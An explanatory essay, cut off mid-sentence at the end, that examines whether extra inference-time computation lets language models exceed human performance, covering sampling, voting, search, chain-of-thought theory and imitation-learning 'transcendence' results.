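# Does longer reasoning take AI models beyond human level? The evidence from inference-time compute

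## What would it mean for longer thinking to go beyond human level?

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The first chatbots used very little. In *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 lecture at Stanford, Noam Brown estimates that asking ChatGPT a question without reasoning costs less than a penny. Since 2024, developers have released models that write pages of reasoning before they reply, attempt the same problem many times, or search among different approaches. These models do far better than their predecessors on hard problems in mathematics and programming. They also learned much of their reasoning from human writing. Longer thinking might take them beyond the level of the people they learned from, or it might only help them reach that level more reliably.

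### How a language model comes to reason

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers collect a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the earlier ones, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens) over the whole collection. A model with no further training is called a base model.

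A base model scores better when it predicts what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right. If most people who write about a puzzle make the same mistake, that mistake is a better prediction than the correct answer. A demonstrator is a person or system whose output a model learns to imitate, and a base model has millions of them, from professional mathematicians to schoolchildren asking for help with homework.

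Developers often follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which is the same prediction exercise on a much smaller, selected set of examples. For reasoning, the examples are problems with solutions worked out line by line, and from them the model learns to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before a final answer. Writing out the steps helps because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a subtotal on line three is still available on line ten. But the model is still learning by imitation, now from a few careful demonstrators instead of a large number of people.

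Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to reach correct answers without giving it the steps. Developers pick problems whose answers a program can check, let the model write its own attempts, and adjust its weights to make the attempts that ended in a correct answer more likely. A clear public example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. According to a revised version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and rewarded the base model by fixed rules, such as whether the answer matched the known one, whether the code ran correctly and whether the output kept to the required format. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7%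 when DeepSeek took a majority vote over several attempts. The answers also grew longer as training went on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes the model going back over its earlier steps, often after a phrase like "wait" or "alternatively".

ARC Prize, the foundation behind a well-known set of abstract puzzles, claimed in mid-2025 that models that reason in one long stream are "always trained explicitly to emulate human-reasoning traces" (*We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*). R1-Zero is an exception, although it had absorbed plenty of human reasoning as a base model. The finished product, R1, stayed closer to human reasoning. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style before applying reinforcement learning, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains.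 According to the *Brief analysis*, pushing the model to keep to one language reduced its accuracy somewhat, so the most readable reasoning may not be quite the same as the best-scoring reasoning.

With so many ingredients, it is hard to tell which ones caused a good result. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that on the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and its reasoning model o1 solved 74%. The 62-point gap reflects both o1's longer chain of thought and the reinforcement learning that taught it to write a useful one, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

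### Three ways to spend more computation

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, sort the methods by where the extra computation goes. It can all go into one longer chain of reasoning. This is simple to run, but a chain that starts from a misconception can recover only if the model notices and corrects the error.

A model can use extra inference-time compute to make many separate attempts at a problem, called samples. A rule then selects the most common answer or the one that a verifier rates highest. A verifier is anything that judges whether a candidate answer is right, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. A reliable verifier can find the one correct attempt in a thousand, which a vote would miss. But more attempts also give an unreliable verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer.

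The computation can also go into guided search, where the system scores unfinished attempts, drops the weak ones and extends the promising ones. This requires a way to score partial reasoning, which is harder to find than a way to score final answers. Many real systems combine these methods.

OpenAI's figures for o1 show that sampling more attempts can raise a fixed model's score. On AIME problems, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. The 93% result depends on the separately trained scoring function as well as the extra attempts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of longer thinking. Sampling helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where a vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%.

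### From o1 to systems that work for weeks

The idea of spending computation at the moment of decision predates language models. Brown cites DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, which relied on search during play for its superhuman strength. In 2022, researchers found that a suitable prompt was enough to make an ordinary language model write out a chain of thought, and that this improved its answers. Voting, which samples many answers and picks the most common one, came at about the same time. It raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a benchmark of competition mathematics from 33.6% to 50.3%, though Brown notes that the benefit flattened out before 100 samples.

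OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview version on 12 September 2024. Its accuracy on the AIME rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and study. The first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence for governments, came out the same month. The report's team wrote in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models were then still "a recent development with uncertain implications". According to ARC Prize, every major laboratory had adopted chain-of-thought methods by the middle of 2025.

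Since then, models have started working for longer. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. In a lecture that treats GPT-5.5 as the current model, he describes 2026 systems that run for days or weeks inside scaffolds, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and carry its partial results forward. Some open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, now also let users turn thinking on or off and limit how much of it the model does, according to Hariri and colleagues.

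### Why the answer matters

Some people hope to keep AI safe by keeping it human-like. Conjecture, an AI company in London, proposed this in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It wanted to build systems whose skill at something like chess would have the same sources as a person's, and to understand them well enough to keep their abilities within a human range. Its later page, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation*, defines the goal as an AI system that follows the same reasoning processes people use. One attraction is that laws, firms and professional habits already cope, more or less, with agents of human ability.

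Today's reasoning models are large opaque models with reinforcement learning on top, an approach Conjecture explicitly rejected. Conjecture planned to limit a system's ability by understanding the system, and imitation was only part of that plan. Still, reasoning models are the closest thing anyone has to a fast imitator of human thought, and they offer a test of one assumption behind the hope, that a system which reasons the way people do will get roughly the results people get, even when it reasons for much longer. Conjecture itself wrote that it did not expect human cognition to be unusually robust when pushed far outside familiar conditions.

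In an older proposal, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) suggested limiting a machine's hardware to the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. They had reason to worry about speed, since neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and a microprocessor ticks about two billion times, although they note that clock speed alone is a poor measure of performance. They also recognized that a machine limited to human speed might still think better than people do.

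They drew that distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as one that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", and a quality superintelligence as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". The hardware cap limits only speed, whereas a plan that relies on imitation may limit quality but does not limit speed.

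Bostrom had very large speedups in mind. His example, which the blogger Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Quality is harder to define. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book, compares it to the difference between people and other animals. The guide also uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking the same cake faster or by baking a better cake. A chimpanzee sped up ten thousand times would presumably still not do algebra. It is much less obvious whether a sped-up person would have a similar limit.

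More immediately, the question matters for safety evaluations, which measure whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Brown says these evaluations typically spend less than $100 on inference, while a determined state could spend $10 million. If longer thinking keeps adding ability, they understate what the model can do.

### Three yardsticks

"Beyond human level" can mean at least three things, and claims about AI slide between them easily.

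- The demonstrator yardstick: the model does better than the people or systems it learned to imitate.
- The equal-time yardstick: the model does better than the best people do when they get the same amount of time by the clock.
- The all-time yardstick: the model does better than anything people have achieved, however long they took.

Suppose a model takes one minute to solve one of the last and hardest problems on the AIME, a contest that gives students three hours for fifteen problems. Most of the people whose writing the model was trained on could not have solved it at all, so the model beats its typical demonstrator, but probably not its best ones, since the training text includes solutions by contest winners. The model passes the equal-time yardstick if even the strongest contestant cannot solve the problem in one minute. But if both have the full three hours, that contestant may well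 solve it too, so the result can depend on the time limit. The model fails the all-time yardstick, as it would on any contest problem, because whoever set the problem had a solution before the exam began.

A model can also pass the all-time yardstick but fail the equal-time one. Suppose it works for two weeks and settles a minor question that no one had answered. Perhaps no specialist had ever spent two weeks on that question, and a good one would have needed only three days.

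Published comparisons often don't fit any of the yardsticks neatly. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions and reported that o1 outscored them, but its announcement gives no time limit for the experts. OpenAI added that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. Its test on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, was much closer to an equal-time comparison. A version of o1 with extra training in programming had ten hours to solve six problems, with up to 50 submissions per problem, the same conditions as the contestants, and it scored at the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold-medal threshold, but with so many tries it relied heavily on the contest's grader to identify the right program.

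The yardsticks also do not match Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality. A speed superintelligence would pass the equal-time yardstick almost by definition, at least on problems that can be solved by thought alone. Given a few days, it would also pass the all-time yardstick, by reaching results that people would otherwise have reached centuries later. So a model that proves a theorem no person has proved could be a better thinker than any mathematician, or it could be an ordinary thinker that has done more thinking.

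## How does more computation at answer time produce better answers?

The simplest way to use extra computation is to ask a model the same question many times. A language model draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so two attempts at a problem usually go differently. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, pass@k, is therefore

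pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a hundred attempts give it a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of producing the correct answer at least once, and 300 attempts give it about 95%. The extra attempts only help if something can pick out the correct answer, because an attempt chosen at random still has only a 1% chance of being correct.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

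In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They let models make up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. To estimate pass@k, they generated a large batch of attempts once and calculated what share of all possible groups of k attempts contained a correct one. If one of ten attempts is correct, for example, half of the possible groups of five contain it, so pass@5 is 50%.

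Coverage rose with more attempts on all five tasks. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

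Much newer models have since scored higher. The 56% also depended on software tests written beforehand, which programmers often don't have for a new bug. The same tests were used to pick out a successful attempt and to grade it.

The chance of failing a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but coverage of a whole benchmark grows much more slowly because the easy problems are solved early and the hard ones remain. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding on half the problems and a 0.1% chance on the other half, expected coverage is about 5% with one attempt, 55% with a hundred and 82% with a thousand. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k attempts often followed the curve c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The curve does not guarantee gains on problems a model has practically no chance of solving. The Pythia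 models, an older open family, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

Some of the rare successes could have been lucky guesses, since the mathematics benchmarks grade only the final answer. To check, the researchers read 105 chains of thought that led Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to correct answers on grade-school word problems, and judged 96 of them sound. Even on problems that the model got right less than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 chains were sound, and three of the other four came from one problem with a wrong answer key. So a rare correct answer usually came with reasoning that a good enough verifier could have recognized as sound.

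### Voting

The researchers' verifiers were not good enough at picking out correct answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems stated in words, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When one final answer had to be chosen, by a vote or with a model trained to score answers, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to only 41.41% over the same range.

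Taking a majority vote among several attempts favors the answer the model is already more likely to give, so it helps when that answer is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among three independent attempts is right if all three are right (0.6³, or 21.6%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%), for a total of 64.8%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time. With 101 attempts, the vote is right about 98% of the time in the first case and about 2% of the time in the second.

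When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with 30% of the votes if the wrong votes are split among the others, which is why Hariri and colleagues prefer the name plurality voting. But a correct answer that turns up in 5% of attempts loses to a common mistake that turns up in 20%, and more attempts make that loss more certain. Voting can remove a model's random errors but not an error it repeats on most attempts. This may be why a vote among 64 attempts barely changed o1's score on the GPQA science questions.

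Best-of-N selection takes the attempt that a scoring model rates highest, so it can in principle pick a correct answer that few attempts reach. A common variant adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three attempts reach answer A with scores of 0.3 each and one reaches answer B with 0.8, best-of-N picks B, while the variant picks A, by 0.9 to 0.8. The variant is safer when the scoring model occasionally makes large errors, but it shares some of voting's bias toward common answers.

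### Search over partial solutions

Completing an attempt wastes computation if it contains an early mistake, say in the second line. Search tries to catch such mistakes early by comparing partial solutions, whereas voting and best-of-N compare finished answers. Hariri and colleagues picture everything a model could write as a tree, with the question at the root, partial solutions at the forks and finished answers at the leaves.

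The ideal score for a partial solution is the probability that a solution continued from it will be correct. A developer can estimate this probability by having the model finish the partial solution many times and counting how often it succeeds. This is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict the probability.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, did this for PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on the MATH problems. They first tried a process reward model trained on human ratings of solutions by GPT-4, but even simple best-of-N selection was enough to exploit its errors. They then trained one on estimates from PaLM's own completions, and used it for beam search. With 16 candidates and four continuations for each survivor, their procedure works like this:

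1. The model writes 16 possible first steps.
2. The process reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four possible next steps for each of those, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. The search repeats the scoring and extending until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds, and then chooses a final answer by weighted best-of-N.

To score candidates more accurately, they also tried lookahead search, which runs each candidate a few steps further before scoring it. Looking k steps ahead multiplies the computation by k + 1, and lookahead generally did worse than the other methods when given the same amount of computation.

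Beam search never returns to a branch it has dropped. Best-first search keeps the other branches in reserve and always extends the one with the highest score, so it can back up to an earlier fork when its current line starts to look bad. Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods behind Go programs such as AlphaGo Zero, also passes results back up the tree. When a continuation ends, its result updates the average for every partial solution that led to it. A standard rule then picks the branch with the largest value of

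Q + c·√(log n / m),

where Q is the branch's average result so far, n is the number of visits to the fork, m is the number of visits to this branch and c is a constant. The square root is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, so one early failure does not rule a branch out for good.

A search may drop every partial solution that leads to the right answer, and no later computation can then recover it. Hariri and colleagues point out that dropping a branch is safe only when the check that rejects it is sound, meaning that it rejects only branches with no correct continuation. For example, a search can safely drop a sudoku grid with two sevens in one row, because adding more digits cannot fix it. Process reward models generally do not guarantee soundness.

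The score that guides a search also has to track correctness. Standard beam search for text keeps the continuations to which the language model assigns the highest probability. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested it in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, a comparison that covered eight open models and more than thirty billion generated tokens. On the AIME and GPQA Diamond, wider beams left accuracy flat or reduced it. This is evidence against search guided by probability alone, but only weak evidence about search with a scorer trained to predict correctness.

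*Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026) describes a simpler method that prunes only once. The model starts many solutions in parallel and stops them all at the same length. It then finishes only the ones with the highest internal confidence scores and takes a weighted vote. If a full solution takes 10,000 tokens, a hundred use a million. Starting a hundred, stopping at 1,000 tokens and finishing the best 20 uses only 280,000. The saving is worthwhile if confidence after 1,000 tokens is a reasonable guide to the final result.

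### What a long chain adds

A model can improve an answer within a single chain of thought by correcting mistakes along the way. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that asking ordinary models to fix their own errors had little effect, so they fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They chose wrong answers that resembled the right one so that the model would learn to repair an attempt instead of ignoring it. The accuracy of the model's latest answer then rose gradually over a long series of revisions, well past the four it had seen in training.

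But the model also revised answers that were already right, and turned about 38% of them into wrong answers. As a rough calculation, suppose each revision repairs a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Over many revisions, the share of right answers settles at f/(f + b). If f is 30%, that share is 43% when b is 40% and 86% when b is 5%. Leaving right answers alone therefore matters as much here as repairing wrong ones. Snell and colleagues dealt with the problem by using a vote or a verifier to choose among all the revisions. With that addition, revising in sequence narrowly beat making the same number of separate attempts.

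A long chain also lets a model do calculations that require many sequential steps. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes the whole text in parallel but depends on the previous layer's results, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces the next token.

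That limit is too low for some problems. One example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a list of a thousand rearrangements. Following the list line by line takes a thousand steps. Combining neighboring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

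*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class AC0, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. AC0 excludes even simple problems such as deciding whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If the same kind of transformer can write T intermediate tokens before answering, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute.

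In the proof, each token acts as one gate. The model looks up the two earlier values the gate needs, applies the operation and writes down the result. The model can then use all its layers again for the next operation. The content of the tokens matters, and Li and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model that wrote a row of dots did no better than one that answered immediately.

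*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on the number of reasoning steps it takes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, which is enough for the five cups. If it grows as a polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

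These theorems depend on several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the problem grows. A deeper model can handle longer lists in one pass, so the theorems do not show that any particular short problem is out of reach.
- Numerical precision is limited. Li and colleagues' AC0 result uses a constant number of bits, while Merrill and Sabharwal let the number grow with the logarithm of the text's length.
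- With that growing precision, the claim that the five cups require intermediate steps depends on a conjecture that two classes of circuits, TC0 and NC1, are different. Researchers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- Li and colleagues allow different weights for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal use one transformer for all lengths, but they idealize its attention, hide the current token from it and slightly generalize the usual normalization step.
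- The theorems cover what some choice of weights could compute. Training may never find those weights.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on made-up exercises. On the five-object rearrangement task, models without a chain of thought mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions, while models with a chain could solve it. Part of the advantage might have come from the extra information in the worked steps, so they trained another group of models to predict the same intermediate results without writing them out and reading them back. That group did much worse than the models with a chain.

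So writing more adds computing power that a single pass lacks. Similarly, few people could follow a thousand rearrangements without working through them line by line. A model that does this in seconds meets the equal-time standard on a routine task, but the theorems don't establish whether it can also find a method that nobody has shown it.

### Matching the method to the problem

The best way to use a given amount of computation depends on how hard the problem is for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted the MATH test questions into five groups by how often PaLM 2-S* solved them in 2,048 attempts, then compared methods at limits of up to 256 attempts.

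On the two easiest groups of questions, beam search got worse as its budget grew, apparently because it found wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly. On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much difference. The best way to use revision also depended on difficulty. Easy questions did best with all the computation in one sequence of revisions, presumably because the first attempt was already close, while harder ones did best with a mixture of revisions and fresh starts. By choosing the best method for each group, the researchers could match or nearly match best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure leaves out the computation used to measure difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question, eight times the largest budget they tested.

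They also asked when it would be better simply to train a larger model. A model with 14 times as many parameters costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much per token to run. If the smaller model can spend the whole difference at answer time, it can multiply its usual inference by

14 + 3 × 13 / R,

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. For R = 0.16, the multiple is about 258, and for R = 22 it is only about 16. The smaller model generally came out ahead on easy and medium questions, or when R was small. On the hardest questions, or when R was large, the larger model was usually the better investment. Extra thinking made up for limited training mainly on problems that the model could already solve some of the time.

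Later experiments pushed the substitution further. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, once the researchers had chosen the best method for each model, scorer and difficulty level. However, the scorer, a process reward model, is also a trained model and contributed to the result.

The best choice also depends on whether the user wants to save tokens or time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that lengthening a single chain used fewer tokens than voting for the same accuracy, but that voting could reach that accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts run in parallel. This matters when models and people are compared on equal time, because a laboratory with enough chips can run a thousand attempts in about the time of the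 slowest one, while a person could do the same only with the help of many others.

No method has proved best overall since then. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best strategy depended on the model, its training, the difficulty of the problem and the amount of computation available. In their 2026 survey, Hariri and colleagues report that the most common combination is a search followed by a vote or a scorer. They argue that any reported score reflects the whole system, including the prompt, scorer and stopping rule, not just the model. They also warn that the simple pass@k calculation assumes independent attempts. Answers from a search usually share their opening steps, so they can all be wrong for the same reason.

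### Checking must be easier than finding

Sampling and search both produce many candidates and keep a few, so they help only if recognizing a good candidate is easier than producing one. Voting needs no separate verifier because it uses an answer's popularity as a sign of correctness, with the limits already described. A model reasoning in a long chain has to judge its own steps when it corrects itself, but not when it carries out a known procedure.

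For some problems, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every large network. In experiments for *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned to check such routes accurately but still could not produce them.

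*The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, which is like the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it in a list. Repeated sampling can exploit the factual gap too, if the right name comes up in one of the attempts and the model recognizes it. More thinking doesn't help if the model never learned the name. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics for their tests partly because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge and has to draw conclusions from it.

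Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has exactly one correct answer, finding it is at least as hard as checking it, because someone who can produce the answer can check any other by comparison. When many answers are correct, the paper notes, producing one gets easier, but telling good answers from nearly good ones may stay hard. Sampling can help with proofs written for the proof checker Lean, because a program can quickly check a proof that may have taken days to find. A plausible business plan takes minutes to write, but it may take years to find out whether it works, so generating a thousand plans is not much more useful than generating one.

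## Can a system trained only to imitate outperform those it imitates?

Many of the systems described so far used a scorer, a checker or reinforcement learning. A pure imitator has none of these, so if it outperforms its demonstrators, the improvement must come from the demonstrations or from how its developers run it.

### Removing individual mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define what it would mean for an imitator to outperform its sources. Several experts, f₁ to f_k, respond to the same inputs, such as chess positions. A reward function scores each response, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test inputs. A learner, f̂, trains on responses from experts picked at random. It transcends them if

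R(f̂) > max R(f_i),

which means that it earns a higher average reward than the best single expert.

An exact imitator cannot outperform the best of the experts it imitates (the paper's Proposition 1). With unlimited data and a free choice of model, the best predictor gives each response the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. Its reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot be higher than the best expert's reward.

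A chess example shows how a system trained only to imitate can outperform those it imitates. Suppose three players face the same three positions. Each player always blunders in one position, a different one for each player, and finds the right move in the other two, so each gets two out of three right. An exact imitator of the group plays the right move with probability 2/3 in every position, so it also averages two out of three. But a program that always plays the imitator's most probable move gets all three right.

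Developers can push a model toward its most probable output by lowering a setting called temperature. They usually raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. In the example, the right move has a 67% probability at a temperature of 1, 80% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.1. According to Proposition 2, sampling at every sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if, and only if, always choosing the most probable response does. The effect is like a majority vote among the experts. But training has already combined the experts' choices in the model's probabilities, so the model needs only one attempt and no extra inference-time compute.

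To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on written records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. The models had only this text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. (On such rating scales, a player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of the time.) At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. At higher temperatures they lost that advantage. The third model did not surpass its players at any temperature. These ratings come from 300 games per model against the chess engine Stockfish, not from games against people.

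Much of the gain came from a small share of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the common view that weak players make mostly reasonable moves and then lose the game with one blunder.

Like a vote among a model's own attempts, this method removes scattered errors but not shared ones, so it works only if different players make different blunders. Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because the errors of the players it imitated weren't varied enough. A player rated 1000 may play much like one rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000 isn't just random error. They also found that, in positions that came up often, players' moves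 varied less as the rating limit rose. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models, and the measure of variety leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is new.

Even when this method works, it mostly picks moves that the demonstrators already favor. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that its success is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

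### Pooling what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates. They are skill denoising (removing mistakes), skill selection and skill generalization. To study all three, the researchers built an artificial world of facts about fictional people, places and things. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge of this world, wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers fine-tuned language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts.

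In the denoising test, a model trained on 100 experts who were each wrong about 80% of the facts completed more than 80% of them correctly at zero temperature. This worked because the experts agreed on the right answer far more often than on any particular wrong one. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Skill selection relies on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 20% in the other's. If 90% of the text in each field comes from its own expert, an exact imitator answers 83% of questions correctly in both fields (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). On an even mixture of legal and medical questions, each expert alone scores 55%. The imitator therefore outperforms both experts at a temperature of 1. This is consistent with Proposition 1, which assumes that every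 expert is equally likely to answer every question. In the simulation, models became nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects.

Breadth of knowledge is the easiest to explain of the advantages chatbots have over individual people. No one person can answer as many questions about law, medicine and chemistry as a current model can, but for each question there is usually someone who could.

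In skill generalization, no single expert knows the answer. For example, the question might be what the capital of a novelist's country of birth is, when one writer knows the country and another knows its capital. After training on 80,000 similar combinations that individual experts did know, a model with one billion parameters answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the novelist's country of birth, it got more than 60% right.

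That last result is a small but clear case of extra thinking taking an imitator past all its demonstrators, since none of the experts could answer any of these questions. Abreu and colleagues note that writing down the intermediate fact turns the problem into skill selection, because each of the two parts is known to at least one expert. If each further combination of two facts also worked 60% of the time, a chain of ten would succeed only about 0.6% of the time. To get through a long argument, a model would have to become much more reliable or correct itself along the way.

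The taxonomy deliberately leaves out "skill discovery", a term it doesn't define but which presumably means finding a method that none of the experts had. The boundary with generalization is blurry, since a new mathematical proof may consist entirely of steps that someone already knew. Still, none of the three routes explains how an imitator would come up with a step that is missing from its data.

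### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Proposition 1 limits how good an exact imitator's output can be, but not the ability needed to produce that output. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of every text on the internet. He argues that this task can require more ability than the smartest person who wrote any of those texts has.

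His first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list could easily pick two primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and must find its factors, which is extremely hard for large numbers. Time creates a similar gap, since someone may spend an hour writing lyrics for a rap battle that a model is trained to predict immediately.

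The proposition and the argument are compatible because the proposition compares the model with the experts' responses, not with the ability of the people who wrote them. In the list of primes, the responses are always right, even though the person who wrote them may have no idea how to factor a large number. A perfect imitator would factor far better than that person, but no better than the text. Similarly, a model that reproduces in seconds a text that took a person a day to write outperforms that person by the equal-time yardstick, even though it writes nothing better than the original.

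The main commenter on Yudkowsky's post agrees that predicting text keeps getting harder beyond human level, but disputes a stronger claim near the end of the post, that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human. Human brains also learn partly by predicting what the senses will report next, and doing that perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Comparing the two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done, and then neither is clearly harder. GPT-4 predicts text better than people can, but would fail at much of what they do. Yudkowsky answered that he was replying to people who thought training on human text could not make a model smarter than whoever wrote the text, and that he had not meant to rank the two tasks.

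Yudkowsky seems to be right on that narrower question, but the conclusion is modest. The training objective rewards superhuman prediction, yet no real network comes close to perfect prediction, and networks may never be able to factor the product of two large primes. Another commenter pointed out that even a model with superhuman abilities would use them to predict ordinary text, including its mistakes. So a model might have abilities that its usual output does not show, and its developers would still need a way to draw them out.

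### Letting an imitator search

Board games show what happens when an imitator gets time to think, because researchers can measure both how strong its moves are and how closely they match people's. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from Maia, a family of chess networks that imitate Lichess players at particular rating levels. At low temperatures, the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate, as Zhang and colleagues' theory would predict. But the network that imitates players rated around 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games, where people also have to move almost entirely on intuition. This suggests that strong players gain something from planning that a network has trouble copying in a single pass.

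Jacob and colleagues therefore added Monte Carlo tree search, the method that explores possible continuations and averages their results. At each step, the search explores the move with the largest value of

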